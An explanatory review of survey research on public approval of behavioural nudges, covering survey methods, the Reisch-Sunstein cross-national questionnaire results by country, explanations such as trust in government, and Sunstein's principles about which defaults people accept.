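# When People Approve of Behavioral Nudges: The Survey Evidence

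## What a nudge is and how surveys ask about it

A nudge is an intervention that steers people's choices without forbidding any option or changing their material incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Nudges work on what Thaler and Sunstein call choice architecture, the way options are arranged and presented. A menu has to list its dishes in some order, and an employer has to decide what happens to staff who never return the pension form. Such decisions affect what people choose, even if nobody intended them to. The nudger is the person or organisation that designs or runs a nudge, such as a ministry, an employer or a shop.

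Governments took up the idea quickly. Britain set up its Behavioural Insights Team in 2010, and similar teams followed in the United States in 2014 and in Australia and Germany in 2015. Meanwhile, philosophers and lawyers argued over whether nudging respects people's autonomy, and researchers began to ask the public about nudges. The answers do not settle the ethical argument. In *Do Europeans like nudges?*, Reisch and Sunstein (2016) concede that people may back a policy because it "sounds good" even though it would fail. They still think the answers are worth having, mainly because officials respond to public opinion.

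### Nudges, mandates, bans and taxes

The goal of eating less sugar is useful for showing what counts as a nudge, and it is typical of this literature. *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* reviewed 32 studies, of which 11 dealt only with health behaviour, and eight of those only with healthy eating.

A government that wants people to eat less sugar can ban the sale of sweets in schools, require food makers to cut the sugar in their recipes, or tax soft drinks. Bans and mandates remove options, and taxes make them more expensive. A nudge, such as moving chocolate bars to a shelf at the back of the shop, leaves them on sale at the same price. The difference between a nudge and a tax is a matter of degree, since walking to the back of the shop is also a burden, and hardly anyone would notice a tax of one cent.

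In *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity*, Petrescu, Hollands and colleagues (2016) asked roughly 1,100 people in each country about five government measures against sugary drinks. They counted smaller portions, differently shaped containers and a different shelf position as nudges. The other two measures were education and a tax. Portion size shows how hard it can be to tell a nudge from a restriction. Under Mayor Michael Bloomberg's proposed limit on the size of sugary drinks in New York restaurants, a customer could still have bought two cups, but the restaurant could not have sold one very large one. In a poll, 60% of New Yorkers opposed the plan.

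Many survey items describe a mandate for one party and a nudge for another. Reisch and Sunstein asked about a rule requiring supermarkets to keep their checkouts free of sweets. The supermarket would have no choice, but shoppers could still walk to the confectionery aisle. A respondent who disapproves may dislike the nudge or may dislike governments giving orders to shops, and would give the same answer in either case. Reisch and Sunstein also asked about a weekly meat-free day in public canteens, which they acknowledged goes beyond a nudge because the canteen serves no meat that day.

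The public draws roughly the same boundaries. Nudges usually get less approval than information and education, and more than bans and taxes. In the British sample of Petrescu and colleagues, weighted to match the census, 84.9% found education acceptable, compared with 67.6% for the change of shelf position, 59.0% for smaller portions, 52.7% for the new container shapes and 45.4% for the tax. In *Taxes, labels, or nudges?*, Hagmann, Siegrist and Hartmann (2018) asked 5,238 people in Switzerland about ways to lower sugar intake. Labels and public health campaigns also drew the most support there.

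### Five ways to cut down on sugar

Suppose the manager of a staff canteen wants her customers to eat less sugar. She could print the calories next to every dessert, or send a noon reminder to customers who have signed up for one, asking whether they really want dessert today. Both are deliberative nudges, which many papers call System 2 or educative nudges. They work by informing people or prompting them to reflect, so a customer who reads the label and does not care about calories will eat what she would have eaten anyway.

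The manager could instead make fruit the default side dish. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, so the fruit comes with the meal and anyone who prefers pudding has to ask for it. Or she could move the sweets from the till to a shelf at the back. Neither change gives customers a new reason to avoid sugar. The default relies on inertia, and moving the sweets relies on people's tendency to buy what is in front of them. Nudges that work through inertia, salience or emotion, whether or not the person notices, are called automatic nudges, or System 1 nudges in many papers.

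She could also put a screen beside the queue and flash a picture of decayed teeth too briefly for anyone to see. That would be a nonconscious influence, one the person is not aware of while it works. Reisch and Sunstein asked about a similar measure, subliminal advertisements in cinemas against smoking and overeating. The picture technically meets the definition of a nudge, since it removes no desserts and changes no prices. But Thaler and Sunstein also required that a nudge be easy to avoid, and a picture no one can see seems hard to avoid, so it is best treated as an extreme case.

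A nudge can work automatically without being hidden. If a soft-drink maker prints the same decayed teeth on the front of a bottle, everyone who picks it up can see the graphic warning, but it still works largely through disgust. The canteen's fruit is also in plain sight, though a customer may not notice how the arrangement affects her. One customer takes the apple without thinking, while another sees what the manager is doing and takes it anyway. So a default or a shelf arrangement can be a nonconscious influence on some people and not on others, whereas the subliminal picture is nonconscious by design. The manager could also put up a notice explaining that fruit is now standard because she hopes people will eat less sugar. This would be an example of transparency, which means telling people that a nudge is present, how it works or what it is for.

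Respondents do not always classify influences as researchers do. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, described workplace and shopping programmes to 2,775 Americans and Canadians, telling some that the programme worked on conscious thought and others that it worked subconsciously. Half of the "subconscious" group rated the influence as more conscious than subconscious, and 17% of the "conscious" group rated it as more subconscious than conscious. All of these respondents had passed a comprehension check. Felsen and colleagues concluded that influences lie on a continuum and that perhaps none affects only one kind of process.

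The terms System 1 and System 2 come from an account of the mind that contrasts fast, effortless processes with slow, deliberate ones. Psychologists dispute whether the mind really contains two such systems, and Sunstein, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, treats them as a useful fiction. The classification of nudges doesn't require the systems to be real, because a calorie label does little for a customer who never thinks about it, while a default can still change what she eats.

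A customer who craves pudding may also wish that she did not crave sweets. That wish is a higher-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Felsen and colleagues list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for an autonomous decision: it fits the person's higher-order desires, she had the time and information to reflect on it, and no covert outside influence was at work. A nudge can meet one condition while breaking another. In their example, an influence lowers a person's hunger without her noticing, which makes it easier for her not to overeat. The influence is covert, but it brings her choice closer to what she wants on reflection. (They use "higher-order desire" a little loosely here, since wanting not to overeat is a desire about conduct.) For someone who is happy to have a sweet tooth, the same influence would be covert and would also work against her higher-order desires.

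### Four ways of asking

Few people have a settled opinion about nudging. Junghans, Cheung and De Ridder (2015), in *Under consumers' scrutiny*, interviewed 20 people in London and found them largely unfamiliar with the concept until the interviewer defined it and gave examples, such as healthier snacks at the till. Survey answers are therefore mostly reactions to the researcher's one- or two-sentence description of a policy the respondent may never have encountered.

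Researchers also differ on what they are measuring. Scheidmeir, Kubiak and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of policies targeting dietary behaviours and physical activity*, reviewed 48 studies and found only three that used the term "acceptability" and defined it clearly. Others measured "support", "attitudes", "perceptions" or "satisfaction", and there is little evidence that the questions measure what they should. It is hard to say how much the wording matters. *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* also reports a Dutch survey of 684 members of a consumer panel, who first rated whether a particular use of a tool was a good idea. They then rated the tool in general on whether it was acceptable, manipulative or a threat to free choice, and on whether they felt resistance to it. The two measures were closely correlated, at between 0.65 and 0.77 depending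 on the tool, but each accounted for only around half of the variation in the other.

The simplest format presents one policy and two answers, "approve" and "disapprove". Reisch and Sunstein used it in a 15-item questionnaire in six European countries, asking: "Do you approve or disapprove of the following hypothetical policy?" The approval rate is the share of respondents who choose "approve". Reisch and Sunstein kept the descriptions brief and mentioned no politician or party, so that respondents would judge only the policy.

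Approval rates are easy to compare, but readers can infer too much from them. If 70% approve of the fruit default, a reader can't tell whether the 70% are keen or merely have no objection, whether the other 30% are mildly irritated or furious, or what people would choose if offered an alternative. Suppose that, of 100 respondents, 70 approve of both the default and a calorie label, 10 approve of only the label, and 20 disapprove of both. The label has the higher approval rate, 80% to 70%. But if the 70 who approve of both prefer the default, it would get at least 70 of the 100 votes in a choice between the two.

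**Rating scales.** A rating scale can distinguish strong supporters from people who are indifferent. Petrescu and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported each policy, how acceptable they found it and how much they favoured its introduction, each on a scale from -3 to +3, and averaged the three answers. They then reported the percentage of respondents who accepted the policy, counting only those with an average above zero. This groups neutral respondents with opponents and discards most of the information about strength of feeling. Their 67.6% for shelf position is therefore not an approval rate in the sense above, because respondents with only two possible answers cannot stay neutral. Any comparison of percentages from the two formats should mention this difference.

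**Forced choices.** A researcher can also ask which of two nudges people prefer, or whether they prefer a nudge to a more traditional policy. This gives a comparison, which an approval rate does not. It cannot show whether people find either option acceptable, since someone who objects to both must still pick one, and a 60–40 split may reflect strong preferences or very weak ones. Judging two policies side by side (joint evaluation) can also produce different answers from judging one alone (separate evaluation). A shelf rearrangement that seems harmless by itself may seem manipulative next to a label that openly informs people. Davidai and Shafir (2020), in *Are 'nudges' getting a fair shot?*, found that the preference for traditional policies over nudges was strong in joint evaluation and much weaker in separate evaluation. Neither setting is obviously the better guide to what people really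 think, since a legislator may have to choose between two bills, while a canteen customer usually encounters one nudge at a time.

A contrastive vignette is a short story written in versions that differ in one detail, and each respondent reads only one version. Felsen and colleagues told some respondents about a company cafeteria that displayed the nutritional content of all its food, and others about one that had made the unhealthy food less convenient to reach. Everyone rated, on a nine-point scale, how much the programme would make them prefer that employer to one without it. Because respondents are assigned a version at random, a difference between the group averages should come from the difference between the stories. Seeing only one version also makes it harder for respondents to guess the hypothesis and answer to please or spite the researcher.

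To check whether the format had shaped their result, Felsen and colleagues had 155 new respondents compare the two cafeterias directly. Respondents favoured the nutrition labels, and their average answer was 0.52 points from the neutral midpoint, close to the 0.48-point gap between the separate groups. The agreement is reassuring but not decisive, because the first number measures a preference between two programmes and the second measures a difference in how much each programme adds to an employer's appeal.

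The larger difficulty is making the versions differ in only one detail. The cafeteria stories differed in whether the influence was said to be conscious or subconscious, but one also described a label and the other a rearranged counter. Petrescu and colleagues pointed out that either difference could have caused a gap between the groups. There was also no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the word "conscious" had attracted people or "subconscious" had put them off. In their own experiment, they described the same intervention to everyone and varied only the account of how it worked, which cited conscious processes, non-conscious processes, or no mechanism at all.

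The number of versions in such designs grows quickly as researchers vary more details. *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption of alcohol, tobacco, and food* (Reynolds, Archer and colleagues, 2019) crossed four policies with three behaviours and three messages about effectiveness, which made 36 versions. Even with 7,058 participants, fewer than 200 people read each one.

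## What people in different countries approve and reject

Much of the evidence on national attitudes to nudging comes from one short questionnaire. Reisch and Sunstein gave it to people in six European countries in 2015, and they and various co-authors later used it on every inhabited continent. People in different countries favor surprisingly similar policies, but the level of support varies a good deal, and the explanations offered for this variation are weak.

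### The questionnaire

Sunstein had already asked Americans about 34 nudges. Reisch and Sunstein kept 13 of them and added two measures that Europeans had recently been debating, sweet-free supermarket checkouts and a weekly meat-free day in public canteens. Nine of the 15 items are about food, and two of those also mention smoking. Three are about green electricity or carbon emissions, and the others are about distracted driving, organ donation and giving to charity.

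Most items are one sentence long and describe an order from the government to a business, as in "The federal government requires calorie labels at chain restaurants". Four open with a purpose, such as reducing childhood obesity. Two state the amount a person would pay unless they objected, about €10 on an air ticket and €50 to the Red Cross. The others mention no cost to the public, and none of the 15 indicates how likely the policy is to work, so respondents had to guess. For example, someone who likes wind power can approve of a green electricity default without considering whether it will raise their bill.

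Two of the items, the meat-free day and the rule requiring subliminal advertisements in cinemas, are not nudges. The meat-free day removes an option. Reisch and Sunstein (2016) counted the advertising as a nudge, though a plainly manipulative one. In *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017) instead called it hidden manipulation, which the standard definition of a nudge excludes. They wrote that they had included it deliberately and expected people to disapprove.

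The market research company GfK translated the English text into the other five languages. Native speakers on the research team, who knew the nudging literature, then translated it back as a check. Respondents saw one item per screen, with "approve" always above "disapprove". For all 15 items, approving means wanting the government to do more, so people who tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes would look like supporters of nudges. This is a bigger problem for comparing countries than for comparing policies, because the tendency may be more common in some countries than in others.

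### Six European countries in 2015

GfK collected the answers online in the first two weeks of September 2015, from 2,033 people in the United Kingdom, 1,022 in France, 1,012 in Germany, 1,011 in Italy, 1,001 in Hungary and 1,000 in Denmark. These are the approval rates that Reisch and Sunstein published, in per cent, with a simple average for each country in the last row:

| Policy | Italy | UK | France | Germany | Hungary | Denmark |
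|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government campaigns** | | | | | | |
| Information for parents on childhood obesity | 89 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 82 | 82 |
| Graphic campaign against distracted driving | 87 | 88 | 86 | 82 | 76 | 81 |
| Cinema messages against smoking and overeating | 77 | 67 | 66 | 63 | 40 | 35 |
| **Mandated information** | | | | | | |
| Calorie labels in chain restaurants | 86 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 63 |
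| Warning labels on very salty food | 83 | 88 | 90 | 73 | 69 | 69 |
| Traffic-light labels on food | 77 | 86 | 74 | 79 | 62 | 52 |
| **Defaults and related choice architecture** | | | | | | |
| Green electricity default, encouraged | 76 | 65 | 61 | 69 | 72 | 63 |
| Green electricity default, required | 74 | 65 | 57 | 67 | 65 | 55 |
| Healthy food in a prominent place in shops | 78 | 74 | 85 | 63 | 59 | 48 |
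| Drivers must say whether they will donate organs | 72 | 71 | 62 | 49 | 54 | 62 |
| Carbon charge on air tickets, with opt-out | 40 | 46 | 34 | 43 | 18 | 35 |
| €50 to the Red Cross on tax returns, with opt-out | 48 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 37 | 14 |
| **Subliminal advertising** | | | | | | |
| Subliminal cinema ads against smoking and overeating | 54 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 25 |
| **Other mandates** | | | | | | |
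| Sweet-free supermarket checkouts | 54 | 82 | 75 | 69 | 44 | 57 |
| Weekly meat-free day in public canteens | 72 | 52 | 62 | 55 | 46 | 30 |
| **Average of the 15 items** | 71 | 69 | 66 | 63 | 56 | 51 |

No country gave majority support to the carbon charge or the Red Cross donation, and only Italy gave it to subliminal advertising. The other 12 policies won majorities in at least four of the six countries.

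Reisch and Sunstein sorted the items into the five types in the table, ranked them by intrusiveness, and averaged approval across the whole sample. Average approval was 76.9% for government campaigns, 78.0% for mandated information, 54.8% for defaults and related choice architecture, 42.5% for subliminal advertising, and 59.6% for the two other mandates. Approval does not fall steadily as intrusiveness rises. People approved of labels that the government requires from companies about as much as the government's own campaigns, and they approved of the two other mandates slightly more than the average default. Reisch and Sunstein concluded that people care more about a policy's purpose than about how intrusive it is.

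Europeans' approval of defaults depends on the policy. The 54.8% average combines four policies that average about 66% with two that average about 33%, and the two unpopular ones take people's money unless they object. Approval of campaigns also varies widely, ranging in Denmark from 35% to 82% across the three campaigns.

How people voted predicted little about whether they approved of nudges. Green voters were somewhat more supportive of the environmental nudges, and liberal-party voters were somewhat less supportive of the health nudges, but Reisch and Sunstein found no party whose voters consistently opposed nudging. Women approved slightly more often than men. Americans answered the 13 shared items much as Italians, Britons, the French and Germans did, although Democrats were often noticeably more supportive than Republicans.

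### Eight more countries in 2016

Sunstein and colleagues surveyed people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea on the same 15 items. They ran the surveys from 22 November to 28 December 2016, and the final samples ranged from 918 people in Russia to 1,137 in Canada. They excluded anyone who finished in less than half the median time or failed one of two attention checks.

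The researchers tentatively expected that the pattern in Europe and the United States would reappear in most of the new countries, and that people in China and Russia would approve of nearly everything, either because they feared punishment for disapproving or because they were used to autocratic rule.

The results fit the first expectation well. Majorities in all eight countries approved of the information campaigns and the food labels, though approval of every label was lowest in Japan. Strong majorities also favoured green electricity defaults, even compulsory ones. Majorities in most of the countries rejected the carbon charge and the Red Cross donation, as they had in Europe. The clear exceptions were China and South Korea, where strong majorities favoured defaults that people elsewhere reject. Brazilians leaned the same way. Most people in Russia and Japan did not approve of asking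 drivers about organ donation, and Sunstein and colleagues could not explain the Russian result.

The second expectation was half wrong. The Chinese approved of nearly everything, but the Russians answered much like Europeans and Americans. South Koreans, who live in a democracy, were almost as enthusiastic as the Chinese. Japan was also a surprise, with the lowest approval of the eight countries on 13 of the 15 items. Russians approved less of the carbon charge, and Canadians less of the Red Cross donation. On placing healthy food prominently in shops, Japanese approval was 47%, about the same as Denmark's 48%.

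The two mandates, sweet-free checkouts in shops and a meat-free day in canteens, drew majority support in every surveyed country except Japan, but the countries' rankings on the two policies differed greatly. Among the other seven countries, Australia had the highest approval of sweet-free checkouts and the lowest approval of a meat-free day. General support for government intervention cannot explain this, since both policies restrict what food a business or canteen can offer. It seems more likely that many Australians want fewer sweets at checkouts but not less meat at lunch.

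The averages for each type of nudge cannot be compared directly with those from the European survey, because Sunstein and colleagues moved the cinema messages from government campaigns to mandated information. Those messages had been the least popular of the three campaigns in Europe, so moving them would have raised the average for campaigns and lowered the average for mandated information even if opinions had been the same in both surveys.

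### Three groups of countries

Putting these results together with the earlier ones from Europe and the United States, Sunstein and colleagues proposed three groups:

- "Principled pro-nudge nations", where strong majorities approve of nudges that have legitimate aims and suit the interests and values of most people. These are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and with some reservations Brazil, Russia and South Africa.
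- "Cautiously pro-nudge nations", where majorities approve of most nudges but by smaller margins. These are Denmark, Hungary and Japan.
- "Overwhelmingly pro-nudge nations", where large majorities approve of nearly everything. These are China and South Korea.

In *Trusting Nudges?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2018) put the same questions to new samples in Denmark, Germany and South Korea. Approval had changed little, and each country stayed in its group. They placed the Flemish part of Belgium among the principled countries. Other researchers' data put Mexico among the enthusiasts and Ireland somewhere in the middle.

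The groups are a convenient summary that Sunstein and colleagues drew up after seeing the answers. In Europe, average approval is about eight points lower in Germany than in Italy, and about eight points lower again in Hungary, yet Germany and Italy share a group while Hungary is in a different one. Answers on single items don't always follow the groups either. Hungarians were keener on the encouraged green electricity default than the British, French or Germans were.

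Nationality is also a weak predictor of any one person's views. In the eight-country survey, differences between countries accounted for about 2% of the variation in approval of government campaigns and 10% to 12% for the other four types. The remaining variation was among people in the same country.

### Does trust in government explain the differences?

Sunstein and Reisch suspect that trust explains much of the difference between countries. People may take a government's backing of a policy as a recommendation if they trust the government, and as a sign that the policy is bad if they don't. In the 2018 survey, people who trusted public institutions more also approved of more nudges. This supports the idea for individuals, but it doesn't show that trust explains why whole countries differ. The 2015 and 2016 surveys didn't ask about trust, so the researchers compared their results with trust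 figures from other sources, chiefly the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

Hungary fits the theory because Hungarians have long had unusually little trust in their institutions, and the country had the worst corruption score of the six European countries. Japan fits it loosely, with confidence in government slightly below the OECD average but rising.

**Denmark** is an exception to the link between trust and approval. Danes have traditionally trusted their government more than almost anyone else in the OECD, yet their average approval of nudges was the lowest in Europe. Reisch and Sunstein noted that trust in Danish politicians had fallen from 54% in 2007 to 37% in 2015, and that a new government had taken office a few months before the survey. But they conceded that trust was still comparatively high. Danish approval was also still low in early 2018, when the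 government was no longer new.

A general Nordic dislike of nudging doesn't seem to be the explanation either. *Public Views on Policies Involving Nudges* (Hagman and colleagues, 2015), cited by Reisch and Sunstein, surveyed 952 people in Sweden and the United States and found strong majorities for a wide variety of nudges in both countries. Sweden, like Denmark, is a high-trust country. The comparison is only rough, because Hagman and colleagues used their own list of policies. In the same survey, people with an individualistic outlook were less likely to approve of nudges, and those inclined to analytical thinking saw nudges as less of an intrusion on free choice.

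Reisch and Sunstein also briefly suggest that Danish approval may be lower because Danes had recently lived through some unpopular health measures, including a tax on saturated fat. Their figures offer some support for this. Danish approval averages 22 points below that in Italy, Britain, France and Germany on the nine items about food, but only 7 points below on the other six. If Danes just distrusted their government, they should be almost as wary of its plans for electricity and organ donation. But they favoured the organ donation plan more than the Germans did and as much as the French did.

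The same split appears in Hungary, where the gap is 16 points on the food items and about 5 on the others. So even in the country that fits the trust theory best, much of the shortfall seems to come from objections to the government meddling with food. Distrust could still contribute to those objections, but it wouldn't explain by itself why the gap is larger for food.

**South Korea** is an exception in the other direction, with high approval of nudges despite low confidence in the government. While Sunstein and colleagues were collecting their data, South Koreans were holding mass protests against President Park Geun-hye, whom they accused of corruption. Confidence in the government had been low for some time, and suspicions of corruption were as widespread as in Hungary. Yet South Koreans approved of nearly all the nudges, while Hungarians were cautious about them. Sunstein and colleagues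 point out that *Nudge* had been a bestseller in South Korea and that the press had discussed the idea at length, though they do not claim that this caused the high approval. They also suggest that South Korean culture is deeply receptive to such policies, but this comes close to restating the finding instead of explaining it.

South Koreans may have wanted their president gone but still trusted the officials who would design a food label. If so, the trust theory still holds, but only for trust in civil servants rather than governments, and that version cannot be tested with the 2016 data.

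Respondents in **China** may not have felt free to disapprove of a government policy in an online form. Sunstein and colleagues accept this possibility, although they promised anonymity. The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating one's real views under social or political pressure "preference falsification." Sunstein and colleagues also suggest that the approval may be sincere. Chinese people may trust their government, or they may find nudges mild compared with the bans and mandates they are used to. Pollution may also have made them keen on environmental policy, since 23 Chinese cities had issued red alerts over air quality in December 2016.

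Some evidence counts against fear as the main explanation for high approval in China. Russians also live under an authoritarian government, yet they disapproved of several policies. South Koreans gave answers close to the Chinese ones while openly demonstrating against their own president. Chinese support for asking drivers about organ donation was also unusually low compared with Chinese support for other policies, and people who were approving out of caution would have had little reason to treat that policy differently.

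None of this shows that the Chinese figures are accurate. Approval rates were between 80% and 90% for both men and women in China, and fear could have raised them by ten points or not at all. A standard way to find out is the list experiment, in which people report how many policies on a list they support, but not which ones. Half the respondents get a list with the sensitive policy added, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates real support for that policy.

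### Majorities for subliminal advertising

People who object to manipulation by governments should find the subliminal cinema advertisement the easiest policy on the list to reject, since the survey item explains that the images pass too quickly for anyone to be aware of them. Reisch and Sunstein found that Europeans did reject it on the whole, and concluded that there is a consensus against manipulative government, at least in this defining case. But approval was still 42.5%, and a majority of Italians supported the policy.

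In five of the six European countries, fewer people approved of a default donation to the Red Cross than of subliminal advertising. Approval was level in Hungary. In Britain, 49% approved of the subliminal advertising, with which the government would influence cinema audiences without their knowledge, and 25% approved of the donation, which would be pre-filled but which taxpayers could see and refuse.

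Another item describes almost the same policy without the secrecy. Cinemas would have to show ordinary public education messages against smoking and overeating. Approval was higher for the open messages than for the subliminal ones by 26 points in France, 23 in Italy, 21 in Germany, 18 in Britain, 10 in Denmark and 3 in Hungary. Secrecy put people off, in some countries a good deal, but it explains little of the low approval in Denmark and Hungary. Only 35% of Danes approved of the open messages, so their 25% approval of the subliminal ones is weak evidence that they object to manipulation in particular.

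The comparison is limited because the same people answered both questions and the wording differed in more than one respect. For example, "advertisements" may sound worse than "public education messages". Still, it suggests that respondents' views of the subliminal item depended heavily on whether they wanted the government to show messages to cinema audiences at all.

Outside Europe, the results for subliminal advertising were more surprising. Sunstein and colleagues found that majorities disapproved in Canada, Japan and Russia, as expected, though substantial minorities approved. Majorities approved in Australia, Brazil and South Africa, and approval was overwhelming in China and one other country. The 2017 draft gives that other country as South Africa, which it also lists among the countries with ordinary majorities, and it leaves out South Korea. The country was almost certainly South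 Korea, since the draft accounts for the other seven. Their 2018 survey supports this, as approval of subliminal advertising was about 34 percentage points higher in South Korea than in the United States after adjusting for age, schooling, trust and other characteristics.

Majorities in five of the eight countries therefore approved of a policy the researchers had included as an example of what people would reject. The researchers had suggested that minority approval, often above 40%, might mark the upper limit of people's willingness to accept violations of autonomy for a good cause. The majorities in Australia, Brazil and South Africa are well above any such limit, and all three countries belong to the "principled" group, as does Italy. The countries in that group therefore don't reliably share a principle against subliminal influence.

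Sunstein and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. People in these countries may not find subliminal advertising especially troubling, or they may find it troubling but think the fight against smoking and obesity is important enough to justify it. A third possibility is that many respondents doubt the images would have any effect and approve because they support the cause. The questionnaire cannot separate these explanations because it gives no information about whether the images work and includes no subliminal campaign for a neutral or unpopular cause.

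Across the eight countries, approval of subliminal advertising was about six points higher among women than among men, and slightly higher among younger people and those with less schooling. Support for subliminal advertising rose by about 1.5 points with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale, whereas support for food labels, defaults and the two mandates fell slightly. Conservatives who dislike government interference in general evidently did not object to subliminal advertising in particular.

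### The age and reach of the data

These surveys are old. The European data are from September 2015, the eight-country data from the end of 2016, and the follow-up data from 2017 and early 2018. Approval in Denmark, Germany and South Korea was largely stable over that period, but three years at most is a short time over which to test stability. All of the surveys predate the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments in many of these countries restricted whether people could leave home. People may since have become less accepting of nudges such as rearranged supermarket shelves, or more accepting because nudges seem mild by comparison.

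The Italian and French samples of 2015 excluded people over 64, and the Hungarian one excluded people over 69. In five of the countries, the nudge questions were part of a longer survey on several subjects, and the earlier questions may have affected respondents' mood. The earlier subjects included Ukraine for the French, the economy for the Germans, and soft drinks, coffee machines, hearing aids and a toll bridge for the Danes. Reisch and Sunstein acknowledge that they could not rule out such effects.

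Online surveys have particular trouble reaching people with little schooling. Sunstein and colleagues could not find enough of them in China, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, so they had to relax their quotas and give extra weight to the less educated respondents they had. Even after this adjustment, 46% of the eight-country sample held a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree, and the median respondent reported 15 years of education, which is far from representative of the populations of Brazil, China or South Africa.

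The researchers think this may have inflated approval of information-based nudges and deflated approval of subliminal advertising, because better-educated respondents approved more of the former and less of the latter. The effects within the sample are small. Each extra year of education was associated with about 0.2 points more approval of mandated information and 0.2 points less approval of subliminal advertising, so a population with five fewer years of education would differ by only about one point on each. That estimate assumes that people who never go online follow the same trend as those who do, which researchers cannot check with an online survey.

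The surveys also don't cover any country in South Asia or the Middle East. Sunstein and colleagues considered surveying India but decided against it, because a sound online survey would have needed many languages and a very large sample, and too few people there had internet access.

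## Approval depends on what the nudge is for

The same person may approve of one default and reject another that works in the same way. Most Europeans accepted automatic enrollment in green electricity, for example, but not an automatic gift to the Red Cross. Sunstein's earlier American survey covered a much wider range of purposes than the international questionnaire, including some that he expected people to find offensive. It therefore shows more clearly how much approval depends on a nudge's purpose.

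### Thirty-four nudges in the United States

In *Do People Like Nudges?*, Sunstein asked a nationally representative sample of 563 Americans to either approve or disapprove of 34 hypothetical policies. Majorities approved of 22 and disapproved of 12. Labels and campaigns about health and safety were the most popular. Approval was 87% for calorie labels in chain restaurants, 86% for labels on genetically modified food, 85% for a graphic campaign against distracted driving, and 82% for advice to parents on childhood obesity. But only 33% approved of an information campaign urging mothers of young children to stay at home, and only 23% approved of one in which a new president tries to convince people that criticism of his decisions is unpatriotic.

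The count of 22 is uncertain. Five of the 22 policies had between 52% and 54% approval, including automatic voter registration and a rule that ballots list the incumbent first, and the margin of error was 4.1 percentage points. Another sample could easily have found that some of these five lacked majority approval.

Thirteen of the policies were defaults. These are their approval rates, in percent:

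| Default | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension plan, government encourages employers | 80 | 88 | 75 | 73 |
| Green electricity, government encourages suppliers | 72 | 82 | 66 | 61 |
| Pension plan, government requires it | 71 | 78 | 67 | 62 |
| Green electricity, government requires it | 67 | 79 | 63 | 51 |
| Wife takes husband's surname | 58 | 61 | 56 | 57 |
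| Voter registration | 53 | 63 | 50 | 39 |
| Carbon charge of about $10 on air tickets | 36 | 43 | 34 | 25 |
| $50 to the Red Cross on tax returns | 27 | 30 | 28 | 20 |
| $50 to an animal welfare charity on tax returns | 26 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Registration as a Democrat | 26 | 32 | 26 | 16 |
| Husband takes wife's surname | 24 | 28 | 23 | 18 |
| $20 a month to the United Way from state employees' pay | 24 | 26 | 25 | 17 |
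| Christian religion on the census | 21 | 22 | 17 | 27 |

Approval of the 13 defaults runs from 80% to 21%, although all of them rely on the same inertia. The two surname defaults are the closest comparison. Approval was 58% when the wife's name changed and 24% when the husband's did, with no difference between male and female respondents on either question. One law "assumes" what women want while the other has husbands "automatically change" their names, but that difference in wording seems too small to explain a gap of 34 points.

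People who like a goal still don't accept every means of reaching it. A government campaign encouraging donations to the animal welfare charity got 52% approval, twice that of the default donation to the same charity. In a separate online survey of 309 people, Sunstein compared defaults that people could opt out of with mandates for the same purpose. Approval was lower for the mandates, falling from 69% to 19% for retirement saving, from 77% to 43% for safe-sex education, and from 56% to 24% for education about intelligent design, the doctrine that a designer created living things.

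### Sunstein's principles

Sunstein infers from the pattern of answers that people reject nudges whose goals they consider illegitimate. More than two-thirds of Democrats disapproved of a default that would have registered voters as Democrats, which suggests they objected to the government favoring any party, including their own. But people can only object to a goal they notice. Sunstein expected people to reject a rule listing incumbents first on the ballot, because being listed first may win candidates votes. A bare majority approved, and he suspects many of them thought only of the ballot's clarity.

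Sunstein's second principle is that people reject nudges that go against the interests or values of most of those affected. The surname defaults are his main evidence. If most couples want the wife to take the husband's name, a default that does this saves them trouble, while the opposite default makes them opt out.

Both principles risk being circular. Sunstein inferred them from which policies respondents approved, without asking whether respondents thought a goal was legitimate or whether a policy suited most people. Anyone defending the principles can therefore say that a rejected policy must have seemed illegitimate or unsuitable. A fair test needs a policy whose fit with people's wishes can be judged without relying on its approval rate.

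The United Way item comes close to such a test. Only 24% approved of the default, even though the cause was an ordinary charity and respondents were told to assume that at least 60% of state employees wanted to give the stated amount. This suggests that a legitimate goal and the wishes of the majority are not enough to make a default popular.

Sunstein therefore adds a third principle, that people must actively agree to certain losses before they suffer them. A government should not take people's money by counting on their inattention. He also states a narrower version, that people reject automatic enrollment in charitable giving when a public institution runs it. He leaves open whether they would accept it from a private employer.

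He had also hoped to show that people reject manipulative nudges, but couldn't. He wrote one item to provoke disapproval, describing a campaign in which obese adults call their condition "a terrible curse", but 57% approved. Even subliminal advertising against smoking and overeating had 41% approval.

### Which losses count

The rule against taking money by default explains the Red Cross result well, but many respondents may instead have doubted that most taxpayers want to give that charity $50. The United Way item weakens this alternative but doesn't rule it out. Up to 40% of employees in that item might not want to give, and some of them would pay anyway because they never got around to objecting. Respondents might be protecting that minority rather than defending a general rule about consent. An item in which 95% of employees wanted to give would help separate the two explanations.

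The carbon charge also fits the rule, since 64% of Americans and 57% of Democrats disapproved of it. Its approval rate was nine points higher than the Red Cross donation's, a difference the rule does not predict. The charge was smaller than the donation, and some respondents may have felt that passengers owe something for the pollution they cause.

Not everyone accepts the rule. Sunstein reports that when Hagman and colleagues described an opt-out climate fee to Swedes and Americans, more than 60% of the Swedes favored it, but fewer than half of the Americans did. Strong majorities in China and South Korea also favored defaults of this kind.

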